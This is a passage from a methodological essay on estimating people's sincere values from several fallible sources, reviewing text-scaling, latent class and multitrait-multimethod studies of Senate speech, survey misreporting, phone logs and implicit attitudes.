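For a document about several topics, the model adds up one such term per topic. Suppose the word "heritage" has a slant of 0.5 and an author at position 0 would use it twice in a long post about the procession. Then an author at +1 would use it about 3.3 times, and one at −1 about 1.2 times. The logarithm of each term is an intercept plus slant times position, so each word is an indicator and its slant is a loading.

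Vafa and colleagues applied the model to speeches and tweets from the US Senate of 2015–2017, without using data on senators' parties or votes. The model's estimates of senators' positions correlated with vote-based ideal points at 0.88 for speeches and 0.94 for tweets. On speeches from three earlier Senates, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87, well above those of two older text methods.

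These comparisons treat votes as the "ground-truth", but votes are also public acts, which a senator may cast to please a party or a state. Vafa and colleagues favour the speeches over the votes for one senator, Bernie Sanders. He ranks as the most liberal senator by his speeches but only 17th by his votes, partly because he voted against a bill to limit surveillance that didn't go far enough for him. Thirty Republicans also voted against it, almost all because they wanted no limits, and the vote-based method can't distinguish his "no" from theirs.

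Text can also mislead, because the model counts words without registering approval or disapproval. Jeff Sessions, a conservative, gave a speech attacking DACA, a programme that let some immigrants who had arrived as children work legally. The speech made him look more moderate because liberals mention DACA far more often than conservatives do. In the town, a resident who complains at length about the procession could easily look devoted to it.

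The model also captures whichever difference between authors best explains how they talk about the same subject, which may not be the difference the researcher wants to measure. Among senators, party explains much of this variation. In a town, the estimated position might reflect age or schooling instead of tradition, if those explain more.

### One program reading posts and messages

If the same program scores both kinds of writing, its mistakes can become part of T. Suppose some residents write "God willing" out of habit, and the program counts this as attachment to tradition. Their scores will be too high in both posts and messages. Averaging over many texts mostly removes mistakes about single texts, but not mistakes about a person's style, because these recur from text to text.

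In the example, T raises the correlation between posts and messages from 0.35 to 0.44. If the researcher ignored T, the three-indicator formula would give posts, messages and behaviour loadings of 0.78, 0.56 and 0.36, instead of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Any bias that two indicators share raises their loadings and lowers the third in this way.

It is better to have both programs read all the posts and messages. If one read only the posts and the other only the messages, the researcher couldn't tell a difference between audiences from a difference between programs. With both sets of scores, the researcher can treat the programs as methods and check how well each program's scores agree among themselves and with the other program's. But mistakes that both programs make will still look like agreement about the value.

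### Two methods that agree on profiles but not on people

Agreement between text-reading methods can mean very different things, depending on what the researcher correlates. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to score 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users on 26 psychological scales, including Schwartz's ten values. One method looked up words in established dictionaries of emotional and social language. The other used the language model GPT-4o to pick out revealing passages and interpret them. GPT-4o then used each method's results to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author.

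For each post, Harry and colleagues correlated the 26 scores from one method with the 26 from the other. The average correlation was 0.71. For each scale, they also correlated the two methods' scores across all the posts. These correlations averaged only 0.06, and no scale's correlation exceeded 0.12.

Both figures can be true if the two methods assign nearly everyone the same general profile. Suppose both give most authors about 5 for benevolence, 3 for tradition and 1.5 for gambling. Any author's two profiles will then rise and fall together, even if the methods disagree completely about who values tradition more than average. If each score is the scale's average plus a deviation, and the two methods' deviations are unrelated, the profile correlation is roughly

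**variance of the scale averages / (variance of the scale averages + variance of the deviations)**

This gives 0.71 when the scale averages vary about 2.4 times as much as the deviations.

Harry and colleagues think the contrast arises because the methods detect the same characteristics but are calibrated differently. However, adding a constant to one method's scores, or stretching them, wouldn't change a correlation across posts, so ordinary differences in calibration can't explain the 0.06. A profile shape shared across cases seems a more likely explanation. The profile correlations appear to use the original scores, whose ranges differ between questionnaires, and the published examples have similar profiles. For instance, five of the six score 2.4 or less on gambling, and all six score at least 4.5 on their highest value. Standardising each scale before correlating the profiles would test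 this explanation.

As predicted, both methods measured more concern for security and achievement in posts on a personal finance forum than in posts on a general one. But a researcher who wants to know whether Anna values tradition more than her neighbour needs the methods to agree on the tradition scale, and their agreement of 0.06 is far too low for that. It is this low even though GPT-4o filled in the questionnaires for both methods, which should have made them agree more.

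### One position behind votes and speeches

Vafa and colleagues used votes only to check their text scores. Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic (2017), in *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, instead derive votes and words from the same position. With one dimension, their model is

**tendency to vote yes = senator effect + proposal effect + position × proposal's slant + noise**

**emphasis on a word = senator effect + word effect + position × word's slant + noise**

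The senator effect for words accounts for some senators talking more than others, and the word effect accounts for some terms being topical that year. Both equations use the same position. The model can add dimensions if the data support them.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to final votes and floor speeches from eight Senates between 1997 and 2012. Because there are far more words than votes, they added a weight for how much each source counts. With votes alone, they found one dimension, the usual left-right one. With equal weights, they found a second, which separated party leaders from ordinary members because leaders talk more about running the chamber's business. With words alone, there were probably five to eight dimensions. A factor common to words and votes may therefore reflect a person's role instead of their values, and the researcher's choice of weight affects the result.

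Kim and colleagues also tried the model on a problem much like the town's, in which behaviour is under pressure and words may be more informative. Members of some parliaments vote as their party tells them. To imitate this, the researchers deleted the votes of everyone except party leaders and whips, which left voting records for less than 4 percent of the Senate. The resulting left–right positions correlated at more than 0.85 with those from the full data, and at more than 0.8 within each party. These are strong correlations for so few votes, although they are higher partly because both sets of estimates used the same speeches.

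The test shows that speeches can stand in for missing votes, but it doesn't show that either is sincere. Kim and colleagues accept that what a senator says may be "a tissue of lies", because their model requires only that senators act consistently as if they held a position. If Anna posts and attends church to keep her bakery's customers, the model will recover the position she presents to them, whether or not she holds it.

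### What the sources share and what they don't

Forcing votes and words to share every dimension also makes the researcher choose the weight between them. Enamorado, López-Moctezuma and Ratkovic (2020), in *Scaling Data from Multiple Sources*, estimate the weight from the data and give each source a factor of its own:

**votes = shared factor + vote-only factor + noise**

**words = shared factor + word-only factor + noise**

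Each factor has its own loadings. To tell the factors apart, the method assumes that the shared factor is unrelated to the other two.

Enamorado and colleagues used 486 votes and 2,532 terms from the 100 members of the 2011–2012 Senate. Their test for separating real dimensions from noise supported one factor shared by votes and words, one specific to words and one specific to votes. The shared factor correlated at 0.94 with a standard vote-based measure of ideology and at 0.97 with Kim and colleagues' positions. The word-only factor ran from national security to the budget. The vote-only factor ran from senators in the Tea Party, a movement for smaller government, to senior committee leaders.

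The factor shared across sources in this model isn't necessarily the person's sincere value. In the town, audience bias affects both posts and questionnaire answers, so their shared factor would contain that bias as well as the value. A sincere value could also end up in a source-specific factor. For example, a resident who never mentions tradition but repairs the church roof every spring may hold a value that shows in his behaviour but not in his writing.

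Weak factors are also easy to miss. In simulations with two real shared factors, Enamorado and colleagues detected the weaker one only 17 percent of the time with 50 people and 53 percent of the time with 100. With 100 people and ten times as many variables in one source, they detected it 83 percent of the time.

All of this assumes linear relationships. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove that researchers can sometimes recover what several views of the same thing have in common even when the relationships are nonlinear. A program learns to summarise each view so that the summaries agree while keeping as much information as possible. Under the theorem's conditions, the summaries contain all the latent variables that the views share and nothing else.

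One condition is that each view is detailed enough to determine every latent variable behind it. A long series of posts might come close, but a single answer on a six-point scale can't. The result also recovers the shared variables only as a group, up to a smooth and reversible transformation. If self-image affects every view, the group contains both the sincere value and self-image, and the theorem gives no way to separate them.

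### Dissent that doesn't reach the vote

Sometimes the researcher wants to know how two sources differ. Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, look for members of the Federal Open Market Committee who opposed an interest-rate decision but voted for it anyway. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan spoke about the risk of inflation, proposed a tighter policy and then voted with the majority to leave rates unchanged.

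Tsang and Yang matched transcripts from 1976 to 2018 with votes, which gave 3,523 records, each for one member at one meeting. Only 244 were "no" votes. A neural network compared what each member said with what the chair said, and learned to predict the member's vote. They treat the predicted probability of a "no" as the member's hidden dissent. Their measure of sincere disagreement therefore depends on how closely a member's remarks, compared with the chair's, resemble those of members who voted "no".

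The network predicted 84.2 percent of votes correctly in new data. Predicting "yes" every time would have been right about 93 percent of the time, but it would have found no dissent. To avoid that, Tsang and Yang showed the network equal numbers of "yes" and "no" votes during training. This makes the scores hard to read as probabilities. If they are accurate for the balanced training data, the actual odds of a "no" are

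**odds implied by the score × 244/3,279**

A score of 0.5 then means a 7 percent chance of a "no", which is the average, and a score of 0.8 means a 23 percent chance. The scores may still rank members correctly, but a score above 0.5 doesn't mean the member probably disagreed.

The scores seem to contain information that the votes lack. Average hidden dissent was higher when inflation was high and unemployment low, while recorded dissent showed no significant link to either. Hidden dissent was also higher at meetings where members' anonymous projections differed more on the right path for interest rates. That disagreement alone explained over 12 percent of the variation in hidden dissent between meetings. Comparing the scores with these projections is a useful check because anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree, but the comparison is between whole meetings, so it can't confirm any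 one member's score.

Tsang and Yang also train their network to recognise disagreement using members who were willing to vote "no". The network has no labelled examples of members who successfully hid an objection, and those members may speak differently from members who are about to record one. Tsang and Yang also assume that the same words indicate the same dissent throughout, although Hansen and colleagues found that members spoke differently once they knew about the transcripts.

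### Anna's estimate

Suppose the researcher has three indicators of Anna's value with loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and, for now, independent errors. Each indicator contributes λ²/(1 − λ²), the ratio of variance due to the value to variance due to error. The contributions are 0.96, 0.56 and 0.33, or 1.86 in total. The researcher also knows how values vary in the town, which contributes another 1. If everything is normally distributed,

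**reliability = 1.86/2.86 = 0.65**

**standard error = √(1/2.86) = 0.59**

The 95 percent interval is therefore 1.16 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

Suppose Anna's posts are 1 standard deviation above the town's average, her questionnaire answers are 0.3 above it and her messages are 1.2 below it. The best weights are λ/(1 − λ²) divided by 2.86, which gives 0.48, 0.33 and 0.23. Her estimate is

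**0.48 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.3 − 0.23 × 1.2 = 0.30**

with an interval from −0.86 to 1.46. Anna could belong to the least traditional fifth of the town or to the most traditional tenth. These loadings also come from differences between residents, which needn't match how one resident's measures vary.

Shared distortions make the estimate less precise. Under the full model at the start of this section, all four indicators give an interval of plus or minus 1.21, which is wider than the interval from three indicators with independent errors. Posts and the questionnaire share some audience bias, so the second adds less information than it would if their errors were independent.

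The estimate of 0.30 includes shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Anna's scores would give 0.46 without shrinkage, and the model multiplies this by the reliability of 0.65. Extreme scores are more likely than moderate ones to contain large errors, so shrinkage reduces the average squared error over the town. However, it also makes unusual people look more typical than they are. Residents whose sincere value is 2 standard deviations above average will get estimates that average about 1.3.

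Anna's estimate also depends on which average the model uses. Enamorado and colleagues let a senator's position depend on party, gender and seniority, among other things. If the town's researcher did the same with occupation, the model would pull Anna's estimate towards that of the average baker. This may improve the estimates overall, but the less Anna writes or answers, the more her estimate reflects bakers in general.

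### When the common factor isn't the sincere value

The interval of 1.16 describes uncertainty about the common factor. Suppose that factor is partly self-image and correlates at only 0.8 with the sincere value. A score with a reliability of 0.65 correlates at √0.65 = 0.81 with the factor. If its errors have nothing to do with the sincere value, it correlates at 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.65 with that value. More indicators bring the score closer to the factor, but can't raise its correlation with the value above 0.8:

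| Indicators | Correlation with sincere value | Interval the model reports | Correct interval for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, as above | 0.65 | ±1.16 | ±1.50 |
| 10 with loadings of 0.6 | 0.74 | ±0.76 | ±1.32 |
| 100 with loadings of 0.6 | 0.79 | ±0.26 | ±1.19 |

With 100 indicators, the researcher would report Anna's value to within about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the correct interval would be more than four times as wide. Even with unlimited indicators, the correct interval would be ±1.18, slightly wider than the model's interval with only three.

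The researcher couldn't find the mistake by checking the model's predictions. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warn that a program that infers what people want from what they do can predict their actions well and still be wrong about what they want, if its assumptions about people are wrong. Similarly, the researcher's model of the residents who join the procession to be seen reproduces every correlation exactly, so it predicts a resident's questionnaire score from the other three indicators as well as the true model does. Testing the model on residents left out of the fitting wouldn't help, because the two models make the same predictions for them too.

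The models would make different predictions if circumstances changed. Suppose Anna sells the bakery and no longer has customers to please. A model that attributes her enthusiastic posts to her sincere value predicts she will keep writing them, while a model that attributes them to her audience predicts they will become more restrained.

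## How have these models performed on real data?

When two models make the same predictions, only outside information can show which is right. Nobody has such information about sincere values, but records exist for some other things that people misreport. For instance, a university's records show which of its graduates got bad grades.

### Three questions and a transcript

Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) used such records to test a latent class model in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*. In 2005 they surveyed people who had graduated from the University of Maryland between 1989 and 2002 and compared their answers with their transcripts. Only about 13 percent of the eligible alumni completed the survey, and the analysis covers 954 of them.

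The researchers asked graduates for roughly the same information in three ways: whether they had ever received a D or an F (the university's two worst grades), whether they had ever received an "unsatisfactory or failing grade", and what their worst grade had been. They deliberately made the second question vague to test whether the model would identify it as the worst of the three.

According to the transcripts, 60 percent of the graduates had received a D or an F. The model had only their answers to work with:

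| Question | Said yes | False negatives: transcripts | False negatives: model | False positives: transcripts | False positives: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D or F | 45.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Unsatisfactory or failing | 25.4% | 59.0% | 45.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Worst grade | 46.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The model correctly ranked the vague question as the worst, and its false positive rates were about right. But it estimated that the two clear questions were almost perfect, when, on each one, about a quarter of the people with bad grades denied having them.

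The likely reason is that people who denied a bad grade once usually denied it again, and the model takes consistent answers for accurate ones. Suppose 25 percent of the people with bad grades deny them every time, and the rest make mistakes at the rates the model estimated. The false negative rate for the D-or-F question would then be

**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.021 = 27 percent**

The same calculation gives 59 percent for the vague question and 26 percent for the worst grade. All three estimates are within a percentage point of the transcripts, so a single group of consistent deniers could explain the whole gap. The error is also in the direction that Spencer's rule predicts. Some of the deniers may have forgotten their grades rather than hidden them, but the low false positive rates suggest that most errors made the graduate look better.

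Kreuter and colleagues report that the model put the share with a bad grade at about 55 percent, closer to the truth than any single question. This figure doesn't fit their error rates. If 55 percent had a bad grade and only 2.1 percent of them denied it on the D-or-F question, about 55 percent of all graduates would have said yes, but only 45.5 percent did. A model with three yes-or-no indicators should reproduce the 45.5 percent exactly. The error rates for each of the three questions imply a prevalence of 45 percent, so 55 percent is probably the share without a bad grade. If so, the model did no better than either clear question on its own.

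A range would have been safer. If at most 3 percent of people without a bad grade claim one, and at most 30 percent of people with one deny it, answers to the worst-grade question imply a true share between 45 and 66 percent. However, those limits are easy to choose when the transcripts are available. A researcher who allowed for at most 10 percent denial would have got a range of 45 to 51 percent, which excludes the true share.

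The same doubt applies to studies that had no records. Kreuter and colleagues describe work by Biemer and Wiesen (2002) on marijuana use, which combined two direct questions with an indirect measure that counted as a yes if a person admitted to anything related, such as drug-related health problems. When the indirect measure disagreed with the direct questions, the model attributed the disagreement to false positives in the indirect measure. That may be correct, but a user who denied using marijuana in both direct questions and then admitted to a related problem would produce the same pattern of answers.

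### When the groups differ only in candour

Kreuter and colleagues also tried Hui and Walter's method, which needs only two questions but requires two groups with different prevalences and equal error rates. They divided the graduates in four ways and used the transcripts to check which assumptions held. These are the results for the D-or-F question paired with the vague one:

| Groups | Different prevalence? | Equal error rates? | False negatives: D or F (true 26.2%) | False negatives: vague (true 59.0%) | Implied share with a bad grade (true 60%) |
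|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Yes, 68% and 52% | Mostly | 2.6% | 28.9% | 35% |
| Low and high grade average | Yes, 91% and 30% | No | 1.7% | 40.9% | 42% |
| Random halves | No, 58% and 62% | Yes | 1.5% | 31.8% | 36–41% |
| Survey mode | No, 59% to 62% | No | 3.5% | 0.0% | 25% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the estimated error rates and the shares who said yes. The random halves have a range because their error rates are averages over three splits.

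The first three versions identify the vague question as the worse one, and Kreuter and colleagues conclude that the method can still work when one assumption fails. That conclusion seems generous, because random halves of the same sample differ in prevalence only by chance, so the estimates depend on luck. The researchers averaged the results across splits because they saw them change from one split to the next.

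Even the comparison of men and women, which comes closest to meeting both assumptions, implies a prevalence of 35 percent. Counting the people who said yes to the D-or-F question would have been more accurate. The model estimated that 17.8 percent of graduates without a bad grade had falsely claimed one on that question, six times the true rate. Many of these supposed false claims must have come from people who admitted a D but didn't call it unsatisfactory. The two groups' error rates also weren't quite equal, since 65 percent of women with bad grades denied them on the vague question, compared with 54 percent of men.

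Survey mode gave the most misleading result. The researchers randomly assigned graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice that they answered by pressing keys, or a web form, so the true prevalence was about equal across the three groups. But people were more candid on the web. On the vague question, 47.6 percent of those with bad grades denied them on the web, compared with 68.0 percent with an interviewer. On the D-or-F question, the figures were 20.0 and 31.5 percent.

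Hui and Walter's method reads the extra admissions on the web as extra bad grades. For each question,

**difference in yes answers = (1 − false negatives − false positives) × difference in prevalence**

The difference in prevalence between groups is the same for both questions, so the question whose answers differ more looks more accurate. Excluding false positives, the share who said yes to the vague question rises from about 20 percent with an interviewer to 33 percent on the web, while the share for the D-or-F question rises only from 42 to 50 percent. The model therefore estimated that the vague question was nearly perfect and that 28.5 percent of people without a bad grade had claimed one on the D-or-F question.

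The model also sorted people into classes very clearly. Its entropy, which measures this clarity, was 0.992 out of 1, the highest of the four versions for this pair of questions. When the researchers paired the vague question with the one about the worst grade, the survey-mode version did give the vague question the higher false negative rate. But it also gave the worst-grade question a false positive rate of 23.7 percent, when the true rate was 2.9 percent.

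This suggests that comparisons between places could be misleading. If people in a village and a suburb differ in candour but not in values, the indicator most affected by an audience will look like the best one, even though it is the least trustworthy.

### Denying it twice

Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Latent class analysis of response inconsistencies across modes of data collection*, applied the two-question method to abortion, a more sensitive subject. The US National Survey of Family Growth asks about abortion twice, first through an interviewer and later on a computer that plays the questions as audio and lets people enter their own answers. Respondents under-report abortions, and researchers generally expect fewer false denials on the computer.

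External data showed how common abortion actually was in different parts of the population. Yan and colleagues could therefore form some groups that probably met the method's assumptions, at least approximately, and others that probably didn't. They also tried more complex models that let people within a group differ. Most of the models gave implausibly low error rates.

The external data give only totals, so they can't identify the people who hid an abortion. Still, the result repeats the main finding about grades on a different subject and in a national survey. It also suggests that asking again with more privacy doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who denies an abortion to both the interviewer and the computer gives two matching answers, which the model is likely to count as true.

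### Earnings in a survey and a register

Even official records contain errors. Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Quality of Survey and Administrative Data with Generalized Multitrait-Multimethod Models*, cite estimates that random error accounts for 24 percent of the variance in official Dutch records of hourly wages and that hospital records in Quebec miss 20 to 30 percent of osteoarthritis cases. Their own study therefore treats both a register and a survey as fallible methods.

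The register belongs to the German Federal Employment Agency and covers about 86 percent of the country's labour force. Oberski and colleagues linked it to a telephone survey of 2,400 people, of whom 2,284 agreed to the linkage. The traits were income from full-time jobs, part-time jobs and "marginal" jobs, which paid up to 400 euros a month free of tax.

Oberski and colleagues adapted the multitrait-multimethod model to income data by allowing for nonlinear relationships and for people with no income of a given kind. Their model also allows for a group whose reported income is unrelated to their true income, for instance because they always answer 400 euros. It placed about 5 percent of people in this group.

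Neither source was close to perfect. The register was more reliable for full-time and marginal jobs, but the survey was more closely related to true income from part-time jobs. Oberski and colleagues suggest that a 2011 change in the rules for reporting part-time work may explain the part-time result. Survey answers also had strong method effects, so errors in one kind of income tended to go with errors in the others. The register had no method effects.

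These results are plausible, and a researcher who trusted either source completely would have missed them. But no third source confirmed them, and the model defines true income by what the register and the survey have in common. Suppose an employer pays someone 500 euros for a marginal job but declares only 400 to keep it tax-free. If the worker also tells the interviewer 400, the two sources agree on the wrong amount, which can make both look accurate in the model. Oberski and colleagues point out that people have a strong incentive to report no more than the tax-free limit.

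### What happened when the assumptions failed

Oberski and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on the assumptions that traits are unrelated to methods and that methods are unrelated to each other. They created 294 artificial cases with three yes-or-no traits and two methods, broke one or both assumptions to different degrees, and calculated the errors that would remain in an unlimited sample.

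Relationships between traits and methods caused the larger errors, mainly in the estimated relationships between the traits. The loadings were less affected, and serious errors appeared only when the relationships between traits and methods were strong. So if the residents who care least about tradition exaggerate the most, the researcher may misjudge how tradition relates to other values.

Relationships between the methods had little effect in the simulation. This is consistent with the algebra of shared bias because the simulated method effects were small. They correlated with the measures at no more than about 0.2, so even a completely shared method effect would add only about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the correlation between two measures. In the invented town, audience bias alone added 0.16 to the correlation between posts and the questionnaire. The simulation therefore suggests that mild shared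 biases matter little, but it didn't test a strong one, such as a wish to look respectable that affects everything a person writes and does.

In a separate simulation based on the German data, samples of 200 gave biased estimates of some quantities and made others look more precise than they were. Oberski and colleagues recommend at least 500 people, which is more than the town has.

### Smartphone use in answers and in logs

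The study most like the town's problem compares what people say they do with logs of what they do. *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys* (Cernat, Keusch and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 1,815 members of a German online panel who had let a company track their web and app use. The five traits it studied were how much people used their smartphones to make calls, exchange text messages, take photos, use social media and browse the web.

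There were also five methods. Three were survey questions: a 5-point frequency scale, a 7-point frequency scale and an open question about hours and minutes per day. The other two were the number of times a person did something and the total time they spent on it, both taken from tracking data for the 30 days before the first interview. To limit the burden, the researchers randomly assigned each person two of the three survey versions, one in each of two interviews about a week apart.

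For many topics, the answers were almost uncorrelated with the logs, though the correlation was somewhat higher for social media. In the model, traits accounted for only about 35 percent of the differences in scores, and methods and random error accounted for the rest. Cernat and colleagues cite an average of 64 percent for traits from earlier research on 2,460 survey questions. The loadings assumed for the invented town correspond to an average of 32 percent, so they weren't especially pessimistic.

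When Cernat and colleagues fitted the model to the survey and the logs separately, the estimated quality of both rose considerably. The three kinds of survey question agreed reasonably well with each other, as did the two measures from the logs. A researcher with only the survey would have had good reason to think it measured smartphone use well, and could not have seen that it disagreed with the logs.

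In the combined model, the logs scored higher on average than the survey questions, especially the logs of time spent, and the 7-point scale scored highest among the survey questions. But the logs of text messages and photos scored poorly. Cernat and colleagues conclude that tracking data shouldn't be the standard for judging survey answers.

Even the logs' better average may be too favourable. Both log measures come from the same recordings, so if the tracker misses a phone, both are too low. For messages, the model first produced an impossible negative error variance. Cernat and colleagues fixed this by allowing the errors in the two message measures to correlate. The estimated correlation was 0.9, and the message logs ended up among the worst measures. Some logs for other topics might also have looked worse if the researchers had allowed the same kind of correlation there.

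Answers and logs may also measure different things. Cernat and colleagues suggest that surveys may capture how much people think they use their phones, while logs capture how much they actually use them. Poor memory and untracked devices could produce the same disagreement. The model's results can't show which explanation is right, because the model assumes that all five methods measure the same trait.

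### Consistent records of part of a life

A browsing log can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who reads the news every morning on an untracked phone will appear to ignore the news week after week. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) examined panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy whose members allow researchers to track their browsing, and found that tracking missed some of the devices or browsers of more than 70 percent of participants.

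In his thesis, *Challenging the gold standard*, Bosch Jover (2023) compared thousands of ways of turning tracking data into a measure of media exposure. He found the same combination of consistency and error on this larger scale, with measures that were highly reliable but had low validity. He judged validity by how well the measures predicted other things they should be related to. Researchers' choices in constructing a measure also substantially affected its quality. For the town, similar choices would include whether to count a resident's visits to church or the hours spent there, and over how many months.

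Other studies also avoid treating any single measure as the standard. *Surveys or digital trace data, which one should we use?* applies the model of Oberski and colleagues to survey answers and tracking data from 1,200 people in Spain, analysing news, communication and entertainment separately. *Measuring Facebook use* uses a hidden Markov model to follow members of a German panel over time. In this model, a person's true behaviour can change between interviews, and both the survey answers and the logs are fallible measures of it.

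### From grades to values

None of these studies measures values, and no study described here or in earlier sections combines public text, private text, self-report and behaviour from the same people. Most combine two sources, such as votes and speeches, public and private accounts, or survey answers and phone logs. How well a model of all four indicators would work for values therefore has to be inferred from these easier cases.

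Grades are among the easiest cases for these models, because a graduate either received a D or didn't, all three questions were about the same fact, and most people could presumably remember it. The model still treated consistent denials as true. People may also be wrong about their own values, which is another reason their answers could be consistently wrong.

For a value that people like to claim, a latent class model would instead overestimate how many hold it. Suppose 120 of the town's 300 residents sincerely value tradition, and a quarter of the other 180 claim to value it in every source. The model would classify those 45 people as sincere and estimate that 165 residents, or 55 percent, value tradition, when the true figure is 40 percent. It would also estimate a false positive rate close to zero.

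The town has one advantage over the alumni survey because its sources are more varied. The graduates answered all three questions in one sitting, so whatever led them to deny a grade in one answer was still present for the next. A resident who exaggerates to neighbours may be more honest with a sister. This variety should reduce shared bias, but the smartphone study shows that very different sources may agree so little that the researcher can't tell whether they contain large errors or measure different things.

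Researchers also can't assume that error rates measured for grades apply to tradition. Rewording the question raised the rate of denial from about 25 to 59 percent among the same people with the same grades. Changing how people answered the vague question moved the rate by another 20 points. If error rates vary this much for one fact, there is little reason to expect them to stay the same for a different subject.

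A better approach would be to check facts closely related to the value. The town's researcher could ask residents how often they attend church or how much they gave towards the procession, look for the same claims in their posts and messages, and compare both with the parish's records. Like the referendum that researchers used to test list experiments, the records would provide true answers, which would show who overstates their participation and in which sources. To correct the scores for tradition itself, the researcher would still have to assume that people exaggerate how much they care about tradition in the same way that they exaggerate what they do for it.

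## Is there one value behind all the measures?

Correcting a score for exaggeration makes sense only if there is a true value that the score exaggerates. Every model so far is based on the assumption that each resident places some definite importance on tradition before anyone asks, and that this one value influences all four indicators. If residents have two such values, or work out an answer only when a question comes up, the models will still produce estimates, but it won't be clear what those estimates measure.

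Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that researchers who use these models can't easily avoid the assumption. They compare three positions. Realists hold that the latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Constructivists hold that the human mind constructs it, and operationalists hold that it is only a weighted sum of the scores.

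If operationalists are right, posts and messages together measure one thing, and messages and the questionnaire measure another, so it makes no sense to ask whether all three reflect the same value. The objection to constructivism is that estimates can be wrong. A researcher who concludes that Anna values tradition less than her neighbour accepts that the true order may be the reverse, so there must be a true order. Borsboom and colleagues allow that a constructivist might explain estimation another way. Their argument also concerns what users of the models have to believe, and researchers can believe in a latent variable that doesn't exist.

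A good fit doesn't show that one value lies behind all the measures. Borsboom and colleagues describe a demonstration in which people's coin tosses, scored as if they were test answers, perfectly fitted a standard model of ability. They also cite a proof that a model that sorts people into types can produce the same averages, variances and covariances as a factor model with one fewer factor than there are types. The town's one-factor correlations could therefore come from two types of resident, traditional and untraditional, with no differences of degree within either type.

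The causal arrows may even point from the indicators to the value. Income, education and neighbourhood make up a person's socioeconomic status rather than result from it, so a rise in salary raises it. Valuing tradition could likewise be a summary of what residents write, answer and do. To tell which is the case, a researcher could look for events that ought to change the value itself, such as a religious conversion. If one value lies behind the indicators, all four should move in proportion to their loadings. If they usually change one at a time, "valuing tradition" is probably a label for the collection.

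### One attitude or two?

Some psychologists think people can hold two attitudes towards the same thing, an explicit one they can report and an implicit one that shows in quick, automatic reactions. Anna might endorse the old customs whenever she reflects on them but feel bored as soon as she hears the brass band. A questionnaire might miss the boredom even if she answered it candidly.

The best-known measure of implicit attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words or pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "procession" is paired with "pleasant" than when it is paired with "unpleasant" supposedly has a favourable implicit attitude to processions. IAT scores often correlate only weakly with questionnaire answers, but that alone is poor evidence that a person has two attitudes. Greenwald and Nosek, in *Attitudinal Dissociation*,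 note that psychologists use the word "dissociation" for anything from a weak correlation to a split in consciousness. *Living sustainability, or merely pretending?* explains that the results may differ because people have two mental entities or only because researchers use two types of measure.

Bar-Anan and Vianello, in *A multi-method multi-trait test of the dual-attitude perspective* (2018), examined whether all measures of a person's attitude to a topic reflect a single attitude. Their data covered the attitudes of 24,015 people to race, politics and the self, with seven indirect measures and at least three self-report measures. A researcher can compare how well a model with one factor per topic and a model with two fit the data. If there are two attitudes, the indirect measures should share something that the self-reports lack, even after the model allows for method effects.

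Unlike an ordinary multitrait-multimethod study, the design cannot measure every trait with every method, because questionnaires are not supposed to measure implicit attitudes. Anything else the indirect measures have in common, such as a reliance on reaction times, can therefore be mistaken for an implicit attitude.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the data. His preprint on this and other studies, *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019), concludes that a model with one attitude fits at least as well as models with two. Vianello and Bar-Anan replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that different modelling choices, also based on theory, lead to different conclusions. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), Schimmack answered that his model is simpler and fits better than their new one. He also called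 it odd that the political IAT loads negatively on their model's factor for the IAT method.

The two models disagree most clearly about what predicts behaviour. These are the standardised effects of each attitude, with both sets of estimates as Schimmack reports them:

| Outcome | Vianello and Bar-Anan: explicit, implicit | Schimmack: explicit, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with another race | −0.24, −0.12 | −0.49, 0.09 |
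| Voting intentions | 0.56, 0.16 | 0.88, −0.17 |
| Past voting | 0.10, 0.66 | 0.71, 0.11 |

In one model, past votes depend almost entirely on implicit attitudes, and in the other, on explicit ones. The implicit and explicit political factors correlate at 0.9, which makes the standard errors of their separate effects about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the factors were uncorrelated. Small differences between models can therefore change which factor appears to have the larger effect.

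Schimmack also argues from the simple correlations. If implicit attitudes are separate, he says, two indirect measures should agree with each other more than either agrees with self-ratings. He compares the IAT with evaluative priming, which tests whether a briefly shown picture speeds up people's reactions to good or bad words:

| Subject | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
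|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a noisy priming task will agree poorly with everything. Suppose the IAT and priming both reflect an implicit attitude and share nothing else. Let s be the loading of the self-rating on the explicit attitude, and ρ the correlation between the two attitudes. Then

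**s² × ρ² = r(self, IAT) × r(self, priming) / r(IAT, priming)**

For race, s × ρ is 0.44. If the self-ratings' loading, s, is 0.8, then the correlation between the two attitudes, ρ, is only 0.55. If s is 0.44, then ρ is 1 and there is just one attitude. For politics, s × ρ is 0.80, and since s can't exceed 1, ρ must be at least 0.80. For self-esteem, the indirect measures barely correlate with each other or with anything else, so they support neither the one-attitude view nor the two-attitude view.

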